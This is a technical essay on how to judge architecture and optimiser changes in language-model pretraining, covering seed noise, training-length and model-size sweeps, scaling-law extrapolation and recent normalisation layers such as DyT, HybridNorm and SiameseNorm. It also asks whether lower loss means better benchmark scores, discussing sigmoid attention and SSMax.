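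DyT caught up much less when the gap is measured in training steps rather than nats. A retrained LayerNorm model passed DyT's 5,000-step loss between steps 2,000 and 2,500, so DyT needed at least twice as many steps, and probably more, since the LayerNorm model was still in the middle of its schedule. By 10,000 steps, the gap in nats had nearly halved, but DyT had still not reached LayerNorm's 5,000-step loss, so it still needed more than twice as many steps.

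DyT also failed to train on some seeds. In Llama-style models with about 89 million parameters, two of six runs stayed near a training loss of 7.4. One failure was on the smallest set and the other on the largest, where it raised DyT's average loss to 5.6 nats, against 3.5 for the standard model. Verma looked for the cause by removing one component at a time on the largest set. All three seeds trained without SwiGLU, at a loss of about 4.48, while two of three failed when a different component was removed. Verma suggests that SwiGLU's multiplication makes activations larger and drives them into the flat part of the tanh. That is plausible, but if the true failure rate were one in three, all three seeds would still train 30 per cent of the time by chance.

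These results contradict the idea that one can swap LayerNorm for DyT at any budget and expect the same loss. They are consistent with the parity with RMSNorm that Zhu and colleagues report for much larger training runs, since even Verma's longest runs used about 5 tokens per parameter at the smallest model size, far short of the usual 20.

### A length sweep with several seeds

Hu and colleagues varied training length, using three seeds for most lengths and completing the schedule in every run. They studied a question more about optimisation than architecture. Some researchers had reported gains from orthogonality constraints, which force the rows of a weight matrix to stay perpendicular to one another. Hu and colleagues' baseline keeps each row's direction on a unit sphere and learns its magnitude separately, without constraining the rows relative to one another. The modified version also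 makes the rows perpendicular within blocks of 32.

In a model with 360 million parameters, the constraint slightly increased the loss at every training length. The table below gives the gaps in thousandths of a nat. The last two columns list the estimated number of extra steps the constrained model would need to match the baseline. One uses the slope of the baseline's loss curve before each length, and the other uses the slope after it.

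| Training tokens | Seeds | Extra loss | 95% interval | Extra steps, slope before | Extra steps, slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4B | 3 | 5.19 | 2.54 to 7.83 | – | 6.0% |
| 28.8B | 3 | 5.09 | 3.53 to 6.65 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 55.4B | 3 | 3.71 | 2.79 to 4.63 | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| 115.2B | 1 | 2.44 | – | 5.0% | – |

Hu and colleagues report needing 6.0, 5.7 and 5.0 per cent more steps at the first, third and fourth lengths, and conclude that the increase stays near 5 to 6 per cent. They calculate the first percentage from the slope after that length and the other two from the slope before it, which makes the series look a little smoother than it is. With either slope, the increase stays between 5 and 8 per cent while the gap in loss halves. This is the same shrinking pattern as in the invented example, but with the opposite sign.

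Every constrained run had a higher validation loss than its unconstrained partner, so three seeds at each length were enough to establish that the constraint hurts. Establishing that the gap shrinks with longer training would take more precise estimates, since a constant gap of 4 thousandths of a nat lies within all three intervals. The evidence for shrinking comes mainly from the longest run, which had one seed and trained on a different portion of the dataset. With that same seed, the gaps at the three shorter lengths were 4.4, 4.4 and 4.1 thousandths of a nat.

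Hu and colleagues found one constraint that helped, which gives the query and key matrices blocks of 64 perpendicular rows, plus a learned matrix that mixes the rows within each block. It lowered the loss by 4.6 thousandths of a nat at the shortest training length, 3.3 at the second and 2.7 at the third, and they describe the gain as shrinking with training length. Converted to steps in the same way, the gain is worth 5.3, 5.1 and 5.6 per cent, so there is no sign that the advantage faded in longer runs of this model. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from -6 to 19 per cent.

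The sweep doesn't settle whether seed noise falls with training length. The standard deviation across seeds, pooled over the baseline and the versions with blocks of 8 and 32 rows, was about 0.0012 nats at 14.4 billion tokens, 0.0009 at 28.8 billion and 0.0005 at 55.4 billion. But at the longest length the seeds also started much closer together in the data, which may account for part of the drop. In the runs with the mixing matrix, the standard deviation rose instead, from 0.0003 to 0.0019. Each estimate is based on three runs, so neither trend is firm, and a team planning long runs cannot safely count on lower noise.

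A second experiment by Hu and colleagues shows a clear crossing, though with one seed per run. They trained a 130-million-parameter model with POET, which learns rotations of a fixed random weight matrix, and compared the result with ordinary training using a tuned AdamW.

| Training tokens | POET | AdamW | POET's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59B | 3.842 | 4.212 | +0.370 |
| 2.0B | 3.102 | 3.163 | +0.061 |
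| 6.0B | 2.843 | 2.835 | −0.008 |
| 30.1B | 2.666 | 2.647 | −0.019 |

At 2 billion tokens, POET's lead is larger than almost any gain discussed so far, and too large for any reasonable amount of seed noise to explain. More seeds at that length would only have confirmed it. At 6 billion tokens, POET is behind by 0.008, which might be noise, but by 30 billion its lead is clearly gone.

### Optimisers whose ranking depends on the budget

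Comparisons of optimisers include more sweeps over training length than comparisons of layers. They face the same statistical problem, since an optimiser that lowers the loss in a short run may not lower it in a long one.

Semenov and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for six lengths between 1 and 16.8 billion tokens. With small batches, six optimisers, led by D-Muon, beat AdamW at 1 billion tokens, and few did worse. In longer runs, AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW rose to second place. AdEMAMix extends AdamW with a second, slower average of past gradients. With batches eight times as large, all but two of the alternatives beat AdamW at 1 and 2.1 billion tokens, but its gap to several of them also narrowed in longer runs.

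Wen and colleagues found a different change in the ranking. Muon did best in their runs with fewer tokens per parameter, but Kron and SOAP overtook it at 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the Chinchilla ratio. The two teams also disagree about whether Muon beats AdEMAMix and a related method, MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to batch size, so a ranking can depend on batch size as well as training length.

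Wen and colleagues measure each optimizer by how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. A well-tuned AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens as any of the alternative optimizers, although several of the papers that introduced them had claimed a factor of 2. Much of the difference came from poorly tuned baselines, so testing at several training lengths doesn't remove the need to tune the baseline.

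Length also limits what the NanoGPT speedrun can show. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) warns that the speedrun's short runs give an incomplete picture of how much an optimiser saves in longer runs. The attention change that passed ten runs in the speedrun is well established at 1,410 steps, but those runs don't show what it does at 100,000.

### What a sweep has to show

A convincing sweep covers at least three training lengths, because with only two the team can't tell a trend from noise in one of the results. Three lengths spaced by factors of four cover a sixteenfold range. Each run needs a learning-rate schedule that finishes at that run's length, and the team should retune the learning rate for both designs at the longest length, or at least check that the best rate hasn't changed.

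Seed noise matters most in the longest training runs, where the loss gap between designs is likely to be smallest. With three runs of each design and seed noise of 0.003 nats, the 95 per cent interval around the gap is about 0.007 nats either way. In the billion-parameter example, this makes the token-equivalent gain uncertain by 5 percentage points either way at 20 billion tokens, 12 at 200 billion and 28 at 2 trillion. A true saving of 10 per cent would be clear at 20 billion tokens but could easily be missed at 200 billion or 2 trillion.

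The expected pattern across training lengths depends on the claim. If the claim is that a new layer makes training more efficient, the token-equivalent gain should hold steady across the sweep, even if the gap in nats shrinks. If the claim is that the layer raises the quality a model can ultimately reach, the gap in nats should persist as the loss curve flattens, so the token-equivalent gain should rise. A falling token-equivalent gain is a reason to doubt either claim, even if the new design is still ahead at every length tested.

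If a gain holds steady over a sixteenfold range of training lengths, it is reasonable to expect a similar gain at a few times the longest length tested. But this is weak evidence about a run a hundred times longer, particularly if that run also uses a larger model.

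## Whether a gain persists in larger models, and what recent normalisation papers show

Teams usually test a new layer on models much smaller than the ones they hope to improve. Someone who reads about a gain at 134 million parameters and plans to train a model with 70 billion has to guess how a 500-fold increase in size will affect the gain.

### Offsets and slopes

Larger models usually get more training tokens too. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, the scaling law simplifies to roughly

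$$L(N) = E + \frac{K}{N^{s}},$$

where the refitted Chinchilla constants give $s \approx 0.36$. The part of the loss above $E$ is the reducible loss.

A modification gives an offset if it lowers $K$ without changing $E$ or $s$. It then cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, and saves the same share of compute, at every model size. If a modification changes $s$, it changes the slope, and its compute saving grows or shrinks as models get larger. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against model size, the lines for the baseline and modified models are parallel if the modification gives an offset and at an angle if it changes the slope.

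The three hypothetical designs below all have a validation loss 0.010 nats lower than the baseline's at 1 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The figures in brackets show how much extra compute the baseline would need to match their loss.

| Pattern | 100M | 1B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.023 (8%) | 0.010 (8%) | 0.004 (8%) | 0.002 (8%) |
| Steeper slope | 0 (0%) | 0.010 (8%) | 0.009 (17%) | 0.006 (27%) |
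| Flatter slope | 0.045 (17%) | 0.010 (8%) | 0 (0%) | −0.002 (−8%) |

Distinguishing these designs requires runs at a second model size, because no number of seeds at 1 billion parameters is enough. A smaller second size works better than a larger one. At 100 million parameters, the gaps differ by more than 0.02 nats, or about five standard deviations of a single-run comparison when seed noise is 0.003. At 10 billion, they differ by only about 0.004 nats, or one standard deviation, and each run takes 10,000 times as much compute as at 100 million.

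But small models are the hardest to tune. If one design is poorly tuned at the smallest size, its curve will look too steep. A third size helps catch this, because a badly tuned point usually lies off the line through the other two.

Few papers report enough sizes for such a test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains for Attention Residuals across several sizes, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about scaling. The re-test by Zhao and colleagues covered only 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, too narrow a range to measure a slope with single runs.

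### Why post-norm can fail in deep models

Larger models usually have more layers, and a design that outperforms the alternatives in a shallow model may not train at all in a deep one. Post-norm is the best-understood example.

Training works out how to change each weight by sending a gradient backwards from the loss through every sublayer. At each sublayer, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by a Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each input number on each output number. If $J_F$ and $J_{\text{Norm}}$ are the Jacobians of the sublayer and the normalisation, the factors are

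$$\text{pre-norm: } I + J_F J_{\text{Norm}}, \qquad \text{post-norm: } J_{\text{Norm}}\,(I + J_F).$$

A deep model multiplies many such factors together. Emadi points out that expanding the pre-norm product gives one term equal to the identity matrix $I$. Part of the gradient therefore reaches the first layer unchanged, however many layers there are. In post-norm, every term contains the normalisation Jacobians of all the sublayers.

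Suppose the residual stream and a sublayer's output both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so post-norm divides it by 1.41, and the gradient on the direct path shrinks by the same factor. The gradient is 64 times smaller after 6 layers (12 sublayers) and about 70 billion times smaller after 36 layers.

The full gradient need not shrink this fast, because the paths through the sublayers can make up for the loss. Emadi's result covers only the direct path, and the experiments did not test whether that path causes the failures. But without a reliable direct path, the gradient depends on the sublayers, which change throughout training. In the 36-layer runs described earlier, post-norm had about 35 sudden gradient jumps per run and pre-norm had 9.

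People keep trying to bring post-norm back because pre-norm has a weakness of its own. Pre-norm doesn't rescale its residual stream, so the stream grows from layer to layer, and later layers need ever larger outputs to change it noticeably. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models with about 390 million parameters in different shapes. The 17-layer model had a perplexity of 17.23, while a narrower 80-layer model had 18.02. Their hybrid of pre-norm and post-norm did better at 33 layers than at 17.

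### Pre-norm and post-norm at three sizes

The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. In 2019, an influential study still found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data. Lourie and colleagues asked whether researchers could have used small models to choose between the two.

They trained Llama-style models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters on educational web pages. For each run they randomly chose the training settings, the number of attention heads and the number of layers (from 2 to 48), so even the smallest size included some deep models. They used 128 configurations for pre-norm at each size. For post-norm they used 511 at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million.

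Each run also gave results at eight training lengths. The team kept the learning rate constant, saved the model at eight points, and continued training from each point while lowering the rate to almost zero. By their compute figures, the main runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, and the extra training from the saved points roughly doubled that.

Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Near the best settings, losses from a random search should follow a predictable distribution, and the share of runs that follow it indicates how wide the range of good settings is. At 134 million parameters and full length, this distribution fit the best half of the pre-norm runs but only the best tenth of the post-norm runs. As models grew, pre-norm runs increasingly clustered near the best loss. Many post-norm runs clustered at a much worse loss and resemble the stalled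 runs in Emadi's experiment.

The team then fitted a scaling law to each design's best losses at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the laws' predictions at 134 million. The predictions were very good for pre-norm and less good for post-norm. When the team refitted the laws to all three sizes, pre-norm scaled better over the range tested.

Beyond that range, the predicted winner depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they did, pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew, but if each had its own, post-norm eventually overtook it. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the held-out models which assumption was right, because both predicted those models' losses about equally well. They chose pre-norm anyway, since it was easier to tune and did better where they had measurements.

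That is a reasonable choice, but the size of the slope difference is less certain. Post-norm had four times as many trials as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes and the same number at the largest. If 128 trials were too few for post-norm at 134 million parameters, its loss there was too high and its curve looks flatter than it should. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that post-norm could benefit from more tuning.

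### Why the projected winner can flip

An invented example shows that a small difference can change which design has the lower loss. Design A has lower losses than design B at all three measured sizes. The last two columns extrapolate each design's scaling law to larger models.

| | 4M | 34M | 134M | 1B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.000 | 3.108 | 2.725 | 2.350 | 1.994 |
| B, with its own irreducible loss | 4.030 | 3.138 | 2.745 | 2.351 | 1.960 |
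| B, with A's irreducible loss | 4.030 | 3.138 | 2.745 | 2.366 | 2.001 |

B is 0.03 nats behind A at the two smaller sizes and 0.02 behind at 134 million parameters. When B's scaling law is fitted with its own irreducible loss, its loss levels off at 1.73, compared with 1.80 for A. B is therefore projected to catch up at about 1 billion parameters and to lead by 0.03 nats at 70 billion. If B had also been 0.03 behind at 134 million, the same method would have projected it to be 0.03 behind at 70 billion. A different seed could easily change one measured loss by 0.01 nats, and that change moves the projected gap by more than 0.06.

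The irreducible loss is so uncertain because the losses of small models are far above it. At these sizes, a scaling law with a low irreducible loss and a shallow slope predicts almost the same losses as one with a higher irreducible loss and a steeper slope. Their predictions diverge only for models large enough to get close to the irreducible loss.

Lourie and colleagues used real runs to estimate the scaling law of a single design several times, each time from a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and their irreducible losses varied widely. A projected gap between two designs may therefore reflect only which runs were sampled.

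Errors grow with distance even when the irreducible loss is known. The fit is then a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the prediction at a target size is a weighted sum of the measured values. For $K$ measured sizes with logarithms $u_j$ and mean $\bar u$, the weight on each value in a prediction at $u_\star$ is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star-\bar u)(u_j-\bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}.$$

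With four model sizes, each double the last, a prediction for the next doubling gives the four reducible losses weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from the smallest model to the largest. For a prediction at 1 billion parameters from models of 4 to 34 million, the weights are −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. With these weights, independent errors of 1 per cent in the four losses produce an error of about 3 per cent in the prediction. In the table of invented designs, a gain of 0.010 nats at 1 billion parameters is only 1.4 per cent of the reducible loss.

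Heavy tuning doesn't remove the problem. Lourie and colleagues' most thorough fit used more than 800 configurations at each of the four small sizes. It predicted the losses of models with 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit, with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, that is about 0.014 nats per token, which is excellent for predicting the loss but too large to establish a gain of 0.01 nats. Some of the error might cancel when comparing two similar designs, but that isn't a safe assumption across a 500-fold increase in size.

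### Recent normalisation layers

Recent normalisation papers have tested much larger models than these. The next table covers four designs in language models. Li and colleagues re-tested Peri-LN and HybridNorm to compare them with SiameseNorm, and the rows for those two designs describe the re-tests rather than the original experiments.

| Design | Tested by | Largest model | Tokens | Tuning | Gap to baseline (nats) | Training lengths |
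|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyT | Zhu and colleagues | 70B | 200B | DyT's starting $\alpha$ tuned at each size, baseline recipe inherited | 0.00 at 34B and 70B, 0.01 worse at 7B and 13B | one |
| Peri-LN | Li and colleagues | 1.3B | 100B | three learning rates for each design | none at the best rate | one |
| HybridNorm | Li and colleagues | 1.3B | 100B | three learning rates for each design | 0.006 worse, each at its best rate | one |
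| SiameseNorm | Li and colleagues | 15B (2B active per token) | 100B | one learning rate at 15B, three at 1.3B | 0.020 better at 15B, 0.039 better at 1.3B | two, at 1.3B |

Neither team mentions seeds or repeated runs, and each figure appears to come from one run. Both teams measured loss on training text, which should make little difference to the comparison if the models saw each passage only once.

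#### HybridNorm and Peri-LN at three learning rates

In Li and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models, the perplexities after 100 billion tokens show how much the learning rate can affect a comparison of normalisation layers.

| Design | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 11.21 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| Peri-LN | 11.25 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| HybridNorm | 10.91 | diverged | diverged |
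| SpanNorm | 11.00 | 10.86 | diverged |
| SiameseNorm | 10.57 | 10.43 | 10.48 |

At the lowest learning rate, HybridNorm's loss is 0.027 nats below pre-norm's (the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities). A team that tested only that rate could have published this as a clear gain. But HybridNorm trains successfully only at that rate, while pre-norm also trains at 0.001, where its loss is 0.006 nats lower than HybridNorm's at the lowest rate. SpanNorm, which also mixes pre-norm and post-norm, is 0.019 nats better than pre-norm at the lowest rate but 0.002 worse when each design uses its best rate.

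When Zhao and colleagues re-tested HybridNorm at a learning rate of 0.0003, it won at 1.2 billion parameters but failed at 3 billion. It also failed when Li and colleagues raised the learning rate at a fixed model size. Both results are consistent with HybridNorm being stable under mild conditions but tolerating little increase in model size or learning rate.

The failure can be at least partly fixed. Li and colleagues divided each update to the normalised stream by $\sqrt{l+1}$, where $l$ is the layer's index, so that deeper layers changed it less. HybridNorm then trained at a learning rate of 0.001 and reached a perplexity of 10.65, which corresponds to a loss 0.018 nats lower than pre-norm's. It still diverged when they shortened the warm-up from 2,000 steps to 300.

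Peri-LN, which normalises the input and output of every sublayer (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, 2026), was as stable as pre-norm and had almost exactly the same loss. Zhao and colleagues had found a small benchmark gain from Sandwich Norm, which also normalises before and after each sublayer, but their baseline lacked QK-norm. Li and colleagues' baseline included QK-norm, which may have left less for an extra normalisation to improve.

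#### SiameseNorm

SiameseNorm keeps two residual streams, $X$ and $Y$. Each sublayer reads both and adds the same output to both, but only $X$ is normalised afterwards:

$$O = F\big(X + \text{Norm}(Y)\big), \qquad X \leftarrow \text{Norm}(X + O), \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + O.$$

The $Y$ stream gives the gradient a direct path, as in pre-norm, while $X$ stays at a fixed size, as in post-norm. The extra normalisations slowed training of the 15-billion-parameter model by only 0.5 per cent.

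The design's lead of 0.039 nats at 1.3 billion parameters would still be significant if seed noise were as high as 0.014, which is more than most repeated-run experiments have measured. It also beat pre-norm in every language-model setting the team reports, so the lead is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from having two streams. The main version also uses the scaling by depth and HybridNorm's arrangement in the $X$ stream, and those two features alone gave 0.018 of the 0.039 nats. With ordinary post-norm in the $X$ stream instead, the lead over pre-norm was only 0.011 to 0.016 nats, depending on the learning rate. A lead of 0.011 nats from single runs is not significant if seed noise exceeds 0.004 nats, so that version needs repeat runs.

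The gain seems to last in longer training. At a learning rate of 0.002, SiameseNorm's loss was 0.038 nats lower than pre-norm's after 100 billion tokens and 0.026 lower after 350 billion. Pre-norm's loss fell by 0.119 nats between those lengths. If the part of that loss that depends on data shrinks with the exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula, pre-norm would need about 41 per cent more tokens to match SiameseNorm's loss at 100 billion tokens and 46 per cent more at 350 billion. Two lengths with one run each cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that the benefit, measured in extra tokens needed, fades with longer training.

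The effect of model size is harder to judge. The lead was 0.08 to 0.12 nats at 390 million parameters, depending on depth, then 0.039 at 1.3 billion and 0.020 at 15 billion. Either an offset or a fading gain would produce this decline. The smallest models trained on only 12 billion tokens, and the largest sends each token through a few of its feed-forward layers, so the models differ in too many ways to estimate how the lead changes with size. Runs at three sizes with the same architecture and the same number of tokens per parameter would distinguish the two explanations.

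#### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

The DyT paper has the largest models of any in the table. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, with RMSNorm and with DyT, and reported the losses to two decimals. DyT's loss was 0.01 nats higher at the two smaller sizes and the same at the two larger ones. The nearly equal losses at all four sizes are good evidence that models with DyT can be trained at that scale and come close to those with RMSNorm.

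The reported losses are rounded too coarsely to show whether the small remaining difference matters. At 200 billion tokens, closing a true gap of 0.01 in loss would take 16 to 20 per cent more tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured 8.2 per cent less training time with DyT on the 7-billion-parameter model. DyT would therefore save compute if the true gap were zero, but would need more compute overall if the gap were 0.01.

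DyT's loss went from 0.01 worse than the baseline's to equal as the models got larger, but this also doesn't show that DyT does better in larger models. Every model trained on 200 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 29 tokens per parameter and the largest about 3, and that difference could explain the change. Rounding or a lucky seed could also produce it.

The tuning favoured DyT. For each model size, the team used runs on 30 billion tokens to choose two starting values of $\alpha$, one for attention layers and one for the rest. The best values fell from 0.8 for attention and 0.2 elsewhere at 7 billion parameters to 0.2 and 0.05 at 34 and 70 billion. The team also added a learned multiplier after the embedding layer, as DyT struggled to train without it. The RMSNorm models used the well-tested Llama 2 recipe, which the team did not tune for this comparison.

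The best starting value of $\alpha$ depended mainly on model width, and was 1.0 everywhere in models with a width of 1,024. A larger starting value also helped Verma's much smaller models, so an unsuitable default may explain part of DyT's large deficit there.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better curve than tanh and chose Derf:

$$\text{Derf}(x) = \text{erf}(\alpha x + s),$$

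where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve derived from the normal distribution, and $\alpha$ and $s$ are learned. In ViT-Base, an image classifier, Derf scored 82.8 per cent on ImageNet, DyT 82.5 and LayerNorm 82.3.

Selection may account for part of this lead, because the team compared many curves on that same classifier and the good candidates differed very little. Without the learned shift $s$, erf scored 82.6, tanh 82.5 and arctan 82.3. Jordan's formula from the section on seed noise, applied loosely to ImageNet's 50,000 test images, gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 points for one run. With that much noise, the best of 20 equally good curves would look about 0.24 points better than it is.

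Derf also scored higher on DNA sequences, with 87.3 per cent against 86.9 for both LayerNorm and DyT. The search scored its candidates only on image classification and image generation, so that selection bias does not affect this result.

Differences in training are another reason to doubt that the image gains carry over to language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that Derf models had a higher training loss than models with normalisation, and concluded that Derf fits the data less closely but generalises better. Image classifiers are trained on the same images many times, so better generalisation can outweigh a worse fit. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once, which makes its training loss nearly the same as its validation loss and leaves little room for better generalisation to offset a worse fit.

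### Seeds, lengths or sizes

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million or 1,024 with 34 million.

An offset is also easier to detect in small models. The hypothetical offset worth 8 per cent of compute lowers the loss by 0.010 nats at 1 billion parameters and by about 0.020 at 134 million. With seed noise of 0.003 nats, the gap between a single pair of runs would typically be 2.4 times its standard deviation at the larger size and 4.8 times at the smaller. The smaller pair also takes a sixty-fourth of the compute.

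The plan below tests a new layer using less compute than training a single billion-parameter model. It starts with a wide search at the smallest model size and uses the results to narrow the search at larger sizes.

| Step | Runs of each design | Compute, in 134M runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tune at 4M | 256 | 0.5 |
| Tune at 34M | 64 | 8 |
| Tune at 134M | 8 | 16 |
| Repeat the best settings on new seeds at 4M and 34M | 16 at each size | 2 |
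| Repeat the best settings on new seeds at 134M | 8 | 16 |
| Train at 134M on four times the tokens | 2 | 16 |
| Total | | 58.5 |

The eight repeats at 134 million parameters would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.003 nats either side of the gap. If the gap is smaller than that, only more seeds would help, since a sweep over training lengths or model sizes would mostly measure noise. Once the gap is clearly larger than the noise, extra seeds add little, and the compute is better used for a longer run or another model size. Someone who plans to train a small model for a very long time should test different training lengths first, while someone who plans to train a much larger model should start with different sizes.

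Lourie and colleagues derive a more formal rule for dividing runs among model sizes when predicting the loss at the next size up. It gives more runs to sizes with a large weight in the prediction and fewer to sizes where each run uses a lot of compute. In their example with four sizes, each run takes four times as much compute as a run at the next size down. The largest size gets about a fifth fewer runs than the second largest but 3.2 times the compute, while the second smallest gets almost nothing because its weight is near zero. The rule covers only errors from limited tuning, and they have not yet tried it in practice.

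Tests on small models cannot rule out a failure like HybridNorm's. If the layer passes them, the next step should be a pair of runs at 1 billion parameters or more, using the final model's learning rate and depth. One pair gives little evidence about a gain of 0.01 nats, but it can reveal that the new design does not train.

### When one large run is enough

Repeating a large run sometimes wastes compute. If the loss gap is ten times the plausible seed noise, a second seed will almost certainly give the same result, and the compute would be better used to tune the baseline. A comparison at the model size and training length a team intends to use also needs no extrapolation, which is the weakest step in any argument from small models.

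SwiGLU is a good precedent. In the one full-length run by Narang and colleagues, its lead was about seven times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, and it also led in their shorter repeated runs.

The argument covers only chance differences between runs. A gap of the same size can also come from a badly tuned baseline, as with HybridNorm's lead at the lowest learning rate, or from stopping a run too early, as with POET's short-lived lead over AdamW.

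## Whether a lower loss means a more capable model

A new architecture can lower the loss across seeds, training lengths and model sizes without making the model better at answering questions or finding facts in a document, in which case the gain is worth little. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some have found that models trained on the same text to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their architecture. Others have found architectures with a loss only a few per cent higher that do far worse on benchmarks.

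### The case for relying on loss

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints of transformers and of Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They measured each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text and its loss on nine benchmarks, where they counted only the correct answer to each question. The two losses followed a curve of the form

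$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}},$$

where $E_{\text{val}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are irreducible losses and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Switching from Llama to Mamba hardly moved it, and neither did changes in model size, context length or optimiser settings.

Lourie and colleagues rely on this result and checked it in their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. On ARC-Easy and several other benchmarks, both designs followed a single trend when accuracy was plotted against loss. This is a fairly mild test, because the two designs differ only in where they normalise.

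The curves are also too coarse to show whether a small drop in loss means a more capable model. They cover most of the loss range of a training run, and two architectures could look identical on that scale while differing by the equivalent of 0.01 nats.

Two models can also have the same loss on the correct answer but differ in accuracy, because accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Suppose both models give the correct answer a probability of 0.30, a loss of 1.20 nats. The first answers correctly if it gives the other three options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but the second gets the question wrong if it gives them 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

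### Two designs that appear to break the link

The strongest counterexamples come from the re-test by Zhao and colleagues. Sigmoid attention finished with a loss 2.4 per cent above the baseline's 2.489, and its average benchmark score was 16 points lower. SSMax (scalable softmax) finished with a loss 3.0 per cent above the baseline's and scored 6 points lower. Zhao and colleagues argue that a ranking by loss alone would have put both designs near the baseline.

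The two designs' losses are 0.058 and 0.074 nats higher than the baseline's, so anyone choosing between designs by loss would have rejected both. These gaps are large by the standards of architecture papers, at roughly five to ten times the gains from QK-norm and Softpick in the same study. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the baseline would need only 65 and 58 per cent of its training tokens, respectively, to reach the same losses.

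The size of the drop in benchmark scores is puzzling. A training run with regular benchmark results gives a rough idea of what size to expect. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model after every tenth of its training. Its average score over ten benchmarks was about 50 per cent after a sixth of its training tokens, about 54 per cent after around 60 per cent of them, and 55.7 per cent at the end.

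| Design | Extra loss (nats) | Benchmark drop (points) | Drop expected from the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 0.058 | 16.1 | about 2 |
| SSMax | 0.074 | 6.2 | about 2 |
| Attention Residuals | 0.328 | 6.1 | about 6 |

The last column is only approximate because it mixes different models, data and benchmarks. Still, Attention Residuals did about as badly as its loss would suggest. Sigmoid attention did far worse than its loss would suggest, and it scored 10 points below Attention Residuals despite a much lower loss.

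Sigmoid attention averaged 32.2 per cent on these twelve benchmarks, and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 31.9. Random guessing would give about 31 or 32. It would be very odd for a model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline to do no better than guessing on easy multiple-choice questions.

The published figures also conflict. Zhao and colleagues report that sigmoid attention dropped about 42 points on LAMBADA and 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven benchmarks. Those drops would lower the average by at most 11 points, but the reported average drop is 16. For SSMax, they report drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every benchmark and no large drop on any, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average drop of 6.2. If the per-benchmark figures are correct, SSMax did about as well as expected from its loss.

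### Whether faulty re-implementation explains the drop

As described earlier, the re-test used a different version of sigmoid attention from the published one. The published version shows no such mismatch between loss and benchmark scores. In 1-billion-parameter models with a context of 2,048 tokens, Ramapuram and colleagues found that sigmoid and softmax attention had matching training losses and average benchmark scores of 49.5 and 49.4 per cent respectively.

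SSMax also gave a different result in its original tests. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained 162-million-parameter models on about 419 billion tokens and found that SSMax lowered the training loss by about 0.008 nats. SSMax multiplies the attention scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a learned number and $n$ is the number of tokens visible from the current position, so a model encounters every $n$ from 1 to the full context length during training.

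Zhao and colleagues appear to use the length of the whole input for $n$ in both designs. Their training and validation sequences all have 1,024 tokens, but many benchmark questions are much shorter. This could explain why the two designs did so much worse on benchmarks than on validation text.

Their sigmoid formula divides every attention weight by $n$. In an 80-token question, the weights would be about 13 times as large as those at the same positions in a training sequence, which could easily disrupt every later layer. In SSMax, $\ln n$ would fall from 6.9 to 4.4, making the attention scores 37 per cent smaller than in training. That is a milder disturbance, and SSMax had the smaller drop. The formula for Attention Residuals doesn't depend on input length, and its benchmark scores were consistent with its loss.

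Sigmoid attention has done poorly on inputs of unfamiliar length before. In one of Ramapuram and colleagues' speech-recognition models, trained on recordings that averaged 10 to 15 seconds, sigmoid's word error rate on a standard test was 5.2 per cent, slightly better than softmax's 5.5. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, sigmoid's was 21.8 per cent and softmax's 9.5.

This explanation is a conjecture. The re-test's version of Softpick also contains $n$, yet it had the best benchmark score. However, Zhao and colleagues define $n$ there as the number of keys, which may mean that they count it separately at each position. Re-running the benchmarks with $n$ fixed at 1,024 would be a simple test. Until someone does that, the two results are weak evidence that a sound architecture can have a good loss but poor abilities.

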